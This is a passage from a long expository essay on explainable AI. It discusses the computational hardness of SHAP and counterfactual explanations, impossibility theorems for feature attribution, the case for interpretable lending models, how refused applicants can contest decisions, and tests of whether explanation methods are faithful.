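Researchers have since found faster methods by changing the definition. The original SHAP averages over applicants who share the facts kept fixed, whereas an *interventional* version fills in the other inputs regardless of those facts. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) shows that the interventional version is fast for decision trees, linear regression and ensembles of regression trees, even with some kinds of dependence between inputs. However, this version can average over applicants who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The same paper proves that other tree ensembles and neural networks remain intractable even in simplified settings. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) identifies width as a central obstacle to computing SHAP for binarized networks, whose weights take only two values.

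A points system with small whole-number weights avoids all of these difficulties if its inputs are independent. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can quickly count the kinds of applicant that such a system, called a perceptron, approves. With 30 equally weighted conditions, for example, the computer can sort a billion kinds of applicant into 31 groups by how many conditions they meet.

Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) survey further models in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* and list *monotonic* ones as easy to explain. In a monotonic lending model, a better value on one input never hurts the applicant. To test whether some of her facts guarantee a refusal, the lender sets every other input to its best value and runs the model once. If the model still refuses, it refuses everyone who shares those facts. With 30 inputs, the lender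 can find a sufficient reason in 30 runs by setting each input to its best value in turn and restoring any that changes the decision, though this may not be the smallest sufficient reason.

Models that decide by looking up similar past cases are harder to explain than their reputation suggests. For yes-or-no inputs, finding the smallest change that reverses such a model's decision is NP-complete. Even for a perceptron, finding this change becomes hard if the changed input must also look realistic and a neural network is used to check that.

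### Settling for a good enough explanation

A lender might accept an explanation that usually holds, or one that is nearly as small as possible. In *The computational complexity of understanding binary classifier decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) study sets of facts that fix the decision with a chosen probability, say 95%, when the other inputs are random. For Boolean circuits, a special case of neural networks, they place the problem of finding a small set of this kind in a class called NP^PP, where just checking a candidate involves a difficult count. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set much closer in size to the smallest than a list of every input would be.

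The loan rule shows one reason probabilities complicate the search. The applicant's default alone makes refusal 75% likely, but also fixing her actual income lowers the figure to 50%. Because adding a fact can weaken the reason, a computer that drops facts one at a time until it can't drop another may stop too early and miss a smaller set. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites a proof that finding a probabilistic reason with no superfluous part is NP-hard even for decision trees. When no probabilities are involved, finding such a reason is fast for trees.

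The problem is easier when the question is about the whole model. Bassan and colleagues in effect measure how often two applicants who share certain facts get the same decision. Under the loan rule, two applicants drawn at random get the same decision half the time. This rises to 5/8 of the time if they share one fact and 3/4 if they share two. Sharing more facts never lowers the average, so dropping facts one at a time now works. This search is fast for any model that runs fast, including a neural network, if the lender measures agreement over a fixed set of past applicants. An auditor who asks which facts a lender generally goes by may therefore get a guaranteed answer with less computation than a customer who asks about her own refusal, though the guarantee covers only the applicants in the data.

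Counterfactuals are also hard to approximate. The formula that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed for finding them adds a penalty for missing the desired output to a measure of how much the input changes. Artelt and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP, no fast method can guarantee a total within even an exponentially large factor of the lowest possible. The proof covers neural networks with a single hidden layer, averaged decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no inputs.

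All these theorems concern the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to explain. Artelt and colleagues note that methods without guarantees often find useful counterfactuals, and they suggest giving up the search for the best counterfactual in many applications. That seems reasonable for an applicant who wants advice, since any change that works can help her and running the model once more confirms that it works. It is a poor answer for someone who needs to know that the lender had no other reason to refuse her. The theory also has little application to inputs that vary continuously, such as income in pounds.

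The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 did not make explanations easy either. According to this hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm whose running time grows slightly more slowly than that, but still far faster than any polynomial. The hardness results above don't assume the hypothesis, so they still hold. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists vertex cover, a problem about networks of points, among those that the new algorithms speed up. Barceló and colleagues use vertex cover to prove that counterfactuals are hard to compute for neural networks, but their proof only requires vertex cover to be NP-hard, and it still is.

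Theorems elsewhere that did assume the hypothesis need a replacement for it. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that a weaker, still plausible hypothesis supports lower bounds of much the same form. Little has changed in practice so far. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this design bring no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

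### What exact scores can't settle

Even if a lender does all the computation needed for exact feature attributions, the attributions may not answer the questions people have. An applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help her, and an auditor wants to know whether the model reacts to something it should ignore. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods can't reliably answer either question.

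The family consists of methods that are complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, such as the average output. It is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one input each, every input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one, have both properties.

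The scores can mislead, as a small example shows. Two models score applicants by income alone. Past applicants are spread equally over four incomes, and each model's score follows a straight line between those incomes.

| Income | £20,000 | £40,000 | £60,000 | £80,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from model A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Score from model B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

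Both models give an applicant who earns £60,000 a score of 0.6, 0.1 above the average. A complete method must therefore attribute +0.1 to her income in both. But earning more would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B.

The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, that the baseline includes values further away, and that the model could be any function made of straight pieces, as many neural networks are. Then for any two ways the output might behave near the applicant, there are two models that behave in those ways and get the same score. If a test based on the scores recognises every rising output with 80% probability, it will also mistake some falling output for a rising one with at least 80% probability, so in the worst case it is no better than guessing.

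So you can't infer from a positive score that more of the input would help, or from a zero score that the model ignores it. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials whose researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' measure of survival. That conclusion doesn't follow without further knowledge of the model.

The scores are still correct under the theorem, since the applicant's income does put her 0.1 above the average. The lender can also get around the theorem's limits in several ways. If the model is known to be linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour. The model's slope at the applicant's income shows the effect of a very small change. The simplest way is to run the model on changed applications. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a model with ten inputs whose output never changes faster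 than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a small change with over 90% probability and no false alarms. They also find that SHAP and Integrated Gradients perform close to guessing in most of their experiments with trained networks, so the problem isn't limited to contrived models.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different theorem, about ranking inputs by importance. Suppose income and rent rise and fall together, so that one training run produces a model that relies mainly on income, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mainly on rent. A ranking that is faithful to each model must change between them. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable from one run to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. The proof takes four lines and has been verified with the proof checker Lean. Ranking the two inputs as tied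 avoids the problem, and also seems more honest.

### What a short account leaves out

Unlimited computing power would remove the first difficulty, but explanations would still need to be short. With 13 yes-or-no inputs, there are 8,192 kinds of applicant and 2^8192 possible rules for approving or refusing them. A note of 600 characters, each chosen from 256 symbols, can take only 2^4800 forms. Most rules therefore can't have a note of their own, so a note meant to describe a whole rule must usually leave something out.

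Rudin's objection that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere is too strong for explanations of single decisions. The explanation "The default and the short job are enough for a refusal" is short, separate from the model and exactly true. It makes no claim about applicants with other histories. Her objection does apply to a simple model meant to stand in for the original on every input. A lender can avoid false explanations by claiming less, but it must still show that the smaller claim is true, which brings back the difficulty of checking.

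Training adds to the difficulty because it adjusts a model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes, usually without rewarding intermediate steps that correspond to ideas people have. Rudin gives the example of a neural network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment, not the patient's lungs. Using the word helped the network fit the training data, so training did not remove it. A true explanation would have been "because of the word portable", which no doctor would accept as a medical reason.

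The theorems above do not excuse an institution, such as a lender, from explaining a model that is simple and merely secret. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this case *shallow opacity*, because the institution could find out how the system reached its output and tell the affected person. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS indicates that people could understand the system if its owner disclosed it.

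### Choosing a model that people can follow

These difficulties support Rudin's case for using interpretable models from the start, but many people in the field assume that such models are less accurate. She criticises a chart in DARPA's announcement of its explainable AI programme for showing accuracy falling as explainability rises without any data to support it.

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule model predicts as well as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin adds that standard machine-learning methods do about equally well on this task, which matters because matching COMPAS would prove little if COMPAS were a poor predictor. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO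 held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on the data, and one from Rudin's group won a prize.

Understanding a model can help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. Simple models also need fewer inputs, so there are fewer chances for clerical mistakes. If people enter each of the 130 or more factors in COMPAS wrongly 1% of the time, independently of the others, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain at least one error.

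Rudin also gives a theoretical reason why accurate simple models might be common. A limited dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls a *Rashomon set*. A larger and more varied Rashomon set is more likely to include a simple model. This is a reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

Finding the best simple model is computationally hard, but the developer faces that problem once, before the system goes into use, whereas a lender with a black box faces a new hard problem to explain each refusal. Rudin reports that her group's software found the best list of rules for the Florida data in under a minute. Another of her methods builds points systems with whole-number weights between −10 and 10, and most of the explanations above are easy to compute for models of this kind. The remaining drawbacks are that simple models take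 skilled analysts time to build and that a company that sells predictions will find it hard to charge for three rules that anyone can copy.

For lending and sentencing, the case for interpretable models is strong enough that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants a black box. Rudin suggests that regulators could impose this burden by forbidding black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least by requiring their makers to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

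Decisions about images are harder to explain, because people can't interpret a short list of pixels. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It is about as accurate as the black boxes it was derived from, and it displays the comparisons it actually uses. But the network has also learned what counts as similar, so a viewer who sees two matching throats can't tell whether it matched their colour, shape or lighting.

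Rudin offers no example of an interpretable model that matches a neural network at writing or interpreting ordinary prose. A bank could still use a language model to read an applicant's documents and fill in her income, past defaults and time in her job. The three-condition rule would then make the decision. The explanation of the refusal would be exact, though the applicant would have to check that the three entries were right.

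## What an explanation can prove about a wrong decision

An exact explanation tells the refused applicant which facts led to the refusal, but she may want to show that the refusal was a mistake. Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and tell them what to change to get a better one. They argue that a counterfactual can do all this without explaining how the model works inside, because it describes how the decision depends on facts about the person.

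In their example of contesting, a lender tells an applicant that her low income led to the refusal. If the lender has her income wrong, she now knows which figure to dispute. Without the explanation, she might have to check tens of thousands of data items. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) object that this is the proposal's only example of contesting, and that it works only because the data are inaccurate or missing. Such an explanation doesn't help someone who accepts the data but disputes what the model infers from them. Selbst and Barocas think most of the value of counterfactuals lies in recourse.

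### Changing the facts or disputing the decision

Recourse is meant to change both the decision and the applicant's likelihood of repaying, for example when she stays in her job long enough to get the loan. Contesting is meant to change only the decision.

Recourse advice is useful to a loan applicant only if she can follow it and the lender still uses the same rule once she has. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could freeze the model for her, or promise by contract to approve her if she meets the stated conditions within a certain time. They also warn that changing one input can affect others. For example, if she changes employers for a higher salary, her time in the job resets to zero.

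The counterfactual "With no past default you would have got the loan" is useless to a loan applicant as advice, but very useful if the default was never hers. Advice to stay in her job would then do harm, since she would wait years for a loan she should have now. Selbst and Barocas argue more broadly that recourse shifts responsibility for bad outcomes from the system's designers to the people it affects.

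### Objecting on the basis of intuition

To challenge what a model infers, a person needs some idea of what it should infer. Selbst and Barocas say that people usually rely on intuition to judge from an explanation whether a decision is justified. Their main example is a model of pneumonia patients that associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Anyone who knows a little about asthma can see the problem. Asthmatics in the data had survived more often because they came to hospital earlier and were treated sooner.

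When a model's explanation conflicts with intuition, either the model or the intuition may be wrong. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns nobody expected. If a model linked survival to skin cancer, even a specialist might not know whether the link was an accident of the data or a real pattern. One company found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. A job applicant who learned that her browser counted against her would find it absurd, but the pattern might be real.

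People can also come up with a convincing intuitive story for almost anything. Selbst and Barocas discuss a well-known image model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing about it, they disagreed over which animal had appeared in the snow until they looked it up. They concluded that the story would have been just as compelling with the animals swapped.

### What it means for a decision to be wrong

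Freiesleben and colleagues ask how much an explanation could prove even if the person's intuition were correct. They distinguish three decisions. Suppose the lender wants to lend to people who repay their loans. It can't know in advance who will repay, so it approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above a threshold, *τ*.

| Decision | The lender approves if | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
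| Normatively correct | *y* = 1 | Whether she would in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | *p*(*x*) > *τ* | The true chance of repayment, *p*, among people with her true facts, *x* |
| Actual | *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ* | The model's estimate of that chance, *p̂*, from the facts on file, *x̃* |

"Normatively" here refers only to the lender's own aims, which may not be good. The loan rule doesn't calculate a chance of repayment, but in effect it puts everyone who meets two conditions above the threshold and everyone else below it.

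Suppose the threshold is 50% and 40 of every 100 people with the applicant's facts would repay. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct, although it is normatively wrong for 40 of them. *Transparency as design publicity* points out that a decision maker can justify a policy it knows will produce mistakes, because the information for perfect predictions doesn't exist, but that this still leaves a gap in the justification of individual decisions. The refusals of those 40 people are therefore not fully justified, but they can't prove they would have repaid because they never get the loan.

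Freiesleben and colleagues then rank what a person could show about a decision, from the strongest ground for reversing it to the weakest.

| Level | What the applicant would show | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would repay | Overruling evidence |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true facts warrant approval | Incorrect input values, predictive multiplicity |
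| Somewhere contestability | The lender decides wrongly about somebody with similar facts | A counterfactual or an Anchor that conflicts with intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for somebody with similar facts | A LIME explanation that conflicts with intuition |

Only the top two levels concern her own case. The lower two are weak grounds because most models make errors somewhere.

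### Errors near the person's case

Their illustrations come from a dataset of 1,000 German credit records. A model refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Intuitively, two such similar requests should get the same answer, and asking for more shouldn't help. If that is right, at least one of the two decisions is wrong. But the wrong one may be the approval that never happened, and the lender could restore consistency by refusing both. (The model is also a poor one. It was right in 68% of test cases, and since 70% of the people in the data were good risks, approving everybody would have done better.)

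LIME samples small variations of a case and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs. Each weight indicates whether raising an input pushes the output up or down for similar cases. For the same German applicant, LIME gave loan size a positive weight. A suspicious weight like this one proves even less than a suspicious counterfactual. Suppose a slightly higher income raises the true chance of repayment from 30% to 32%, while the model's estimate falls from 20% to 18%. The model has the direction wrong, but with a threshold of 50% it still makes the right decision about everyone in this range.

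Anchors searches for conditions that keep the model's decision the same in nearly all similar cases, so its output is an approximate, local version of a sufficient reason. A person can compare these conditions with her own view of what should be sufficient, but Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a conflict again proves only that there is an error somewhere near the case being explained.

On this point, they understate what their assumptions imply. If an applicant meets conditions that really are sufficient for approval, then refusing her is the wrong decision. Their counterexample involves a person who doesn't meet the conditions, so it doesn't show otherwise. Their broader conclusion still holds, because the proof doesn't use the Anchor. The applicant needs only the refusal and a true rule about what is sufficient, and such rules are hard to establish. Even a very high salary isn't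 always sufficient for a loan, because large debts can outweigh it.

The paper considers only whether evidence should reverse a decision. Wachter and colleagues mention that contesting a decision could also aim to cancel it and leave the matter undecided. The German applicant's counterfactual seems a good argument for having a person look at his application again, even though it is a poor argument for giving him the loan.

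### Evidence about the person's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that they think should overturn a decision. They also argue that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, may already entitle people to this evidence.

*Predictive multiplicity* means that equally accurate models give different answers for the same person. Suppose the lender learned its rule from past loans, and repeating the same procedure from a different random starting point produces a rule that approves anyone with a sufficient income. On 100 test records, the two rules disagree about 20 people. Ten have a sufficient income, a past default and a new job, and ten have a low income, no default and a long-held job. Half of each group repaid, so each rule is right about ten of the 20, and the two rules are equally accurate overall. Only the new rule would give our applicant the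 loan.

The paper proposes that lenders draw many models at random from their development process and tell each applicant how many would approve her and how many would refuse her. If 70 out of 100 refuse her and 30 approve her, at least 30 are wrong, whatever the correct decision is. A theorem in the paper generalises this by showing that the smaller share is a lower bound on the probability that the process produces a wrong decision about her.

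If refusal is the correct decision, then all 70 models that refuse her are right, and so is the lender. The bound therefore doesn't mean that her refusal has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. The split is better evidence that the decision was arbitrary than that it was mistaken. When the models divide evenly, the lender has no evidence of its own for choosing the one that refuses her. The random draw is essential, because an applicant who could search through enough models might find one that approves her. A lender that trains only one model will never find any disagreement.

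*Incorrect input values* provide the clearest proof that a decision was wrong. Suppose the default on file belongs to someone else with the same name. The applicant actually has a good income, no default and a new job, so the lender's own rule approves her. This argument assumes that the model is right about people with those facts, but the lender can hardly deny that without casting doubt on its model.

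A counterfactual supplies half of this proof. If the lender says "With no past default you would have got the loan" and the applicant has a document showing that the default isn't hers, the two together establish that the refusal was wrong by the lender's own rule. Wachter and colleagues' example works, but only for errors of this kind. A sufficient reason is less reliable. Suppose an applicant fails all three conditions because she has a past default, a short time in her job and a low income. The lender could truthfully tell her that the default and the short time in her job were enough for a refusal. If she then disproves the default, the lender will still refuse her, because her low income and short time in her job are also enough. She needs to know what the lender would decide on her corrected facts. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling people what data the lender used and letting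 them run the model on a limited number of other inputs.

*Overruling evidence* concerns facts that the model doesn't consider. Our applicant may have done the same work for ten years and changed employers only because her old firm closed, but the rule records only a short job. Similarly, if software flags a student's essay as cheating, the student could produce drafts and a version history. The paper appeals to the principle of total evidence, that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available.

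It supports this with a theorem that more evidence never makes decisions wrong more often, provided that the lender knows the true probabilities. However, the proof works only if the lender's threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repayment. Suppose the threshold is 80% and there are 200 applicants whose files look alike, of whom 170 would repay. The lender approves them all and makes 30 mistakes. New evidence then splits them into two groups of 100, with 95 who would repay in the first and 75 in the second. The lender now refuses the second group and makes 80 mistakes, because it approves five people who default and refuses 75 who would have repaid.

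The principle holds if we count costs instead of mistakes. A threshold of 80% makes sense for a lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If it earns 1 unit on each repaid loan, its mistakes cost 120 units before the new evidence and 95 after. The evidence therefore helps the lender, but a larger number of creditworthy people go without a loan. An individual applicant will usually submit only evidence that favours her, which the theorem doesn't allow for either.

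Overruling evidence is also the hardest kind to use. The lender has no model of how ten years in the same trade affects repayment, so the applicant has to explain why it should matter, and the two sides end up negotiating. Some mistakes cannot be proven with any evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an applicant who looks certain to default but would later win the lottery and repay.

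### Challenging the lender's principles

All three kinds of evidence appeal to the decision maker's own principles. Freiesleben and colleagues choose this basis because people settle most disputes by negotiating outside court, and a lender should listen to an argument that it has made a mistake by its own standards. This assumes that the lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and that it will admit an error when it sees one. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real disputes are more adversarial.

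Selbst and Barocas note that one lender may try to minimise defaults while another tries to maximise profit. Proof that the applicant would repay doesn't show that a profit-seeking lender should lend to her. A predatory lender could use accurate predictions of default to find people in underserved communities who would accept a higher interest rate than their risk requires. The model would have no error, and an explanation of it wouldn't reveal the practice.

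An applicant might accept that the lender applied its rule correctly but still object to the rule. She might say that time in a job is an unfair condition because young people can't have much of it, or that the threshold is too strict. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such objections aside because research on fairness already covers them. This keeps their definitions precise but excludes some of the most important challenges. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that we can't expect citizens to abide by the outputs of algorithms whose standards they may reasonably reject.

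British school students made such a challenge in 2020, when the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to set their final grades because the pandemic prevented in-person exams. According to Pursuit's *What is the law when AI makes the ‘decisions’?* (2021), critics complained that students had no way to appeal their grades. After protests and concerns about socioeconomic discrimination, teachers' assessments replaced the algorithm's grades, without students having to prove that any particular grade was wrong.

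Explanations can prove more when the objection is to the factors the rule uses. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, gives the example of an applicant who learns that the lender would have approved the same application from someone aged 50 or younger. If the lender isn't allowed to consider age, this counterfactual is direct evidence of a breach, and nobody needs to judge how age affects repayment. This kind of counterfactual wouldn't reveal a rule that leaves out age but uses time in the job, which is partly a proxy for age.

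Selbst and Barocas want records of how a rule was developed and is used, so that people can judge whether it is reasonable. These would cover what the developers tried to predict, which data they collected, what alternatives they considered, and how staff use the output. The records can help explain why the lender has the rule, which a description of the rule can't do.

### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

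An explanation, in the sense used so far, describes what led to a decision, while a justification gives reasons why the decision is right. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that justifiability serves contestability better than openness about how an algorithm works. They call an algorithm justifiable if it can help people understand why its decision is correct. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) likewise argues that people need to know what a system is for and how the organisation uses it, as well as how it weighs the inputs.

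Philosophers distinguish the *context of discovery*, how someone arrived at a conclusion, from the *context of justification*, the reasons that support it. Górski applies this distinction to credit. We expect a judge to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, not to describe the brain activity behind her decision. A judge who relies on an expert's report can't just say that the expert decided, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should be held to the same standard. He calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction", because they satisfy a formal requirement but give the customer nothing she can dispute.

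The German applicant would have more to argue with if the lender had to say why a loan of 1,344 was too risky for him. He could argue that the stated reason was false, irrelevant or outweighed by a better one. He can't dispute a list of weights in this way, because it contains no claim about what is right.

Henin and Le Métayer tried to formalize this exchange in 2021 with Algocate. Freiesleben and colleagues describe it as an interactive tool that generates evidence for and against a decision by reference to explicit norms. They consider the idea sound but hard to put into practice, because somebody has to write all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments.

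*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes how such a ranking can work in law. A past case can supply one rule that favours the plaintiff, another that favours the defendant, and a priority rule for when they conflict. In lending, the rules might be "refuse an applicant with a past default and a new job" and "approve an applicant with ten years in the same trade". Our applicant wins if the lender ranks continuous work above time with one employer. If the ranking is reversed, she at least knows which priority to challenge. A court may be unable to write down every norm, but a lender with three conditions should be able to.

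A serious weakness of justifications is that they can hide bias. In his comparison with judges, Górski includes personal biases in the context of discovery, and a well-written judgment can conceal them. A lender could refuse an applicant because of her neighbourhood and justify the refusal by her past default. The default might be real and the argument valid, even though other applicants with the same default got loans. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case file and the output of technical explanation methods, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invention. That would make it easy to produce good reasons for any decision. To find out whether the stated reason was the actual one, the applicant would still need a faithful explanation, or at least the chance to run the model with a different address.

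## Tests of whether explanations report the real reasons

A loan applicant who suspects she was refused because of her address could ask the lender to run the model again with a different one. If the decision changes and the lender's explanation never mentioned her address, the explanation was unfaithful. She can show this without knowing how the model works. Researchers test explanation methods in much the same way, though their tests don't all measure the same thing. They make a change, predict how it should affect the explanation or the model if the explanation is faithful, and check whether it does.

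### Scrambling the model

If an explanation depends on what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's answer. Until then, researchers had often chosen a method by how appealing its maps looked.

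"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested maps meant to show which pixels influenced a network's output. The experiment replaced the learned weights of Inception v3, a network that names the object in a photograph, with random numbers in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the maps from each stage with the originals. Maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the output, changed as more weights were randomized. So did the maps from a method called GradCAM. But guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network, gave practically the same maps for the randomized network as for the trained one. Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, failed in the same way.

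"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes a test on networks trained with shuffled labels. The training pictures showed handwritten digits, and a 3 might be labelled 7. The networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels but could only guess on new pictures. Guided backpropagation, a method for explaining a network's answer, still marked most of the digit as evidence for that answer.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. A viewer could still make out the bird in a photograph after several stages of scrambling the network, although the signs of the scores lost all relation to the original ones almost immediately. The method multiplies slopes by pixel values, so the picture stays visible even when the slopes are random. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical tool that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.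 The maps looked very similar to the edge detector's output, which could also seem to highlight sensible evidence for the network's answer.

Scrambling a network's weights can expose a bad explanation method, but passing this test doesn't show that a method is good. A method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass, because different weights would give different noise. Whether a method fails can also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, where one network had learned to name the digit and another the shape. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. When an image contains only a digit on a black background, there is little else to highlight, so a faithful map may look much the same as a drawing of the edges.

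### Deleting the inputs that an explanation ranks highest

A deletion test checks whether a particular explanation is faithful to the model. The tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest, runs the model again and measures how far the output drops. This drop is called *comprehensiveness*. The tester can also keep only those inputs and remove everything else, and the drop is then called *sufficiency*. If the explanation is faithful, the drop should be large when those inputs are removed and small when only they are kept.

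The false explanation that our applicant's income was too low fails the deletion test. If the tester deletes her income, the lender still refuses her, because it refuses everyone with a default and a short time in their job. But a true explanation can also fail the test. Suppose another applicant has a low income as well as a default and a short time in their job. If the tester deletes any one of these facts, the other two still guarantee a refusal, so none of the three seems to matter.

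*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can even rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a second lender refuses anyone who has no guarantor and also has a past default or an unpaid bill. Half of all applicants have no guarantor, one in ten has a default, and one in ten has an unpaid bill, all independently. The lender refuses an applicant with all three problems. The tester deletes a fact by averaging over applicants who may or may not share it.

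| Explanation of the refusal | Share refused if the tester keeps only this fact | Share refused if the tester deletes only this fact |
|---|---|---|
| Past default | 50% | 100% |
| No guarantor | 19% | 50% |

The default looks like the better explanation when the tester keeps only one fact, because it makes a refusal much more likely by itself. The missing guarantor looks better when the tester deletes one fact, because the unpaid bill can still lead to a refusal without the default. Both results are correct, but an applicant who wants to know which single problem to fix should use the deletion test, since clearing the default would not reverse the refusal.

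Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "accurately represents the model" leaves several things unspecified, including the explanation's claim and which comparisons are relevant to it, so whoever picks a measure should justify it by the explanation's purpose. That seems right, and it means that a vendor's description of its explanations as "faithful" provides little information unless the vendor also names the test.

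Testers also have to replace a deleted input with something, such as a black or blurred patch in a photograph. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement. A photograph with black patches is also unlike the network's training images, so the network's output may fall because the picture is strange, not because the patch covered important information. A procedure called ROAR avoids this by retraining the model without the deleted inputs, but it then tests a different model. If income and rent rise and fall together, a model retrained without income can learn to use rent instead, and income will seem not to have mattered to the original model.

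Explanations of language models have a similar problem. One attribution method may concentrate its scores on three words while another spreads them over a paragraph, so deleting words in proportion to their scores removes different amounts of information. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that the usual measures may therefore penalise some methods unfairly, and proposes a correction for the expected loss.

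### Planting a known cause

Some researchers test explanations on models built so that the reasons for their outputs are known. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network behaves in one specific way, and pair each network with artificial data. They compare the approach to unit tests in software, which check one small piece of a program at a time.

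Several of their networks reproduce situations that could mislead an explanation method in practice. In one, a feature cancels another, as when a patient's normal temperature means little because she has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In another, the importance of one input depends on a second, as when a credit score weighs salary differently for old and young clients. In a third, a value of zero is meaningful. A heart rate of zero is very informative, but a method that multiplies by the input's value may give it a score of zero. Another network has inputs that don't affect its answer, so any method that gives them a large score is wrong.

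Planting a cause only in the data isn't enough, because the model may not learn to use it. If a developer creates records in which repayment depends on income, a model trained on them could instead use something correlated with income. An attribution method that reported this faithfully would then score badly. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem by building the model as well as the data. When they tested common methods, they found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implemented one of them, which users could not have noticed from the explanations.

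But hand-built networks are small and tidy, and a method that handles each behaviour separately may still fail on a trained network that mixes them. Researchers can instead change part of a trained model and record what happens. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) did this with 116 features inside a language model, patterns of internal activity that researchers had extracted from it. SHAP's scores correlated at 0.26 to 0.28 with how much each feature mattered when the researchers changed it. In the linear version of the test, SHAP's correlation with whether a feature pushed the output up or down was about zero (−0.05), compared with 0.41 for the weights of a linear classifier. This fits the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues that a positive score needn't mean that increasing the input would raise the output.

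### Comparing methods with each other

When the cause of a decision isn't known, a developer may run several explanation methods on it and hope that they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used such methods in their work. Of the 25, 22 almost always used more than one method on a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded if the methods named different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs, but not if only the scores differed, since the methods use different scales. One recalled a refused loan where one explanation showed bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

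Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on the 20-feature German credit records that Freiesleben and colleagues later used. It was stronger still for a model that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top words.

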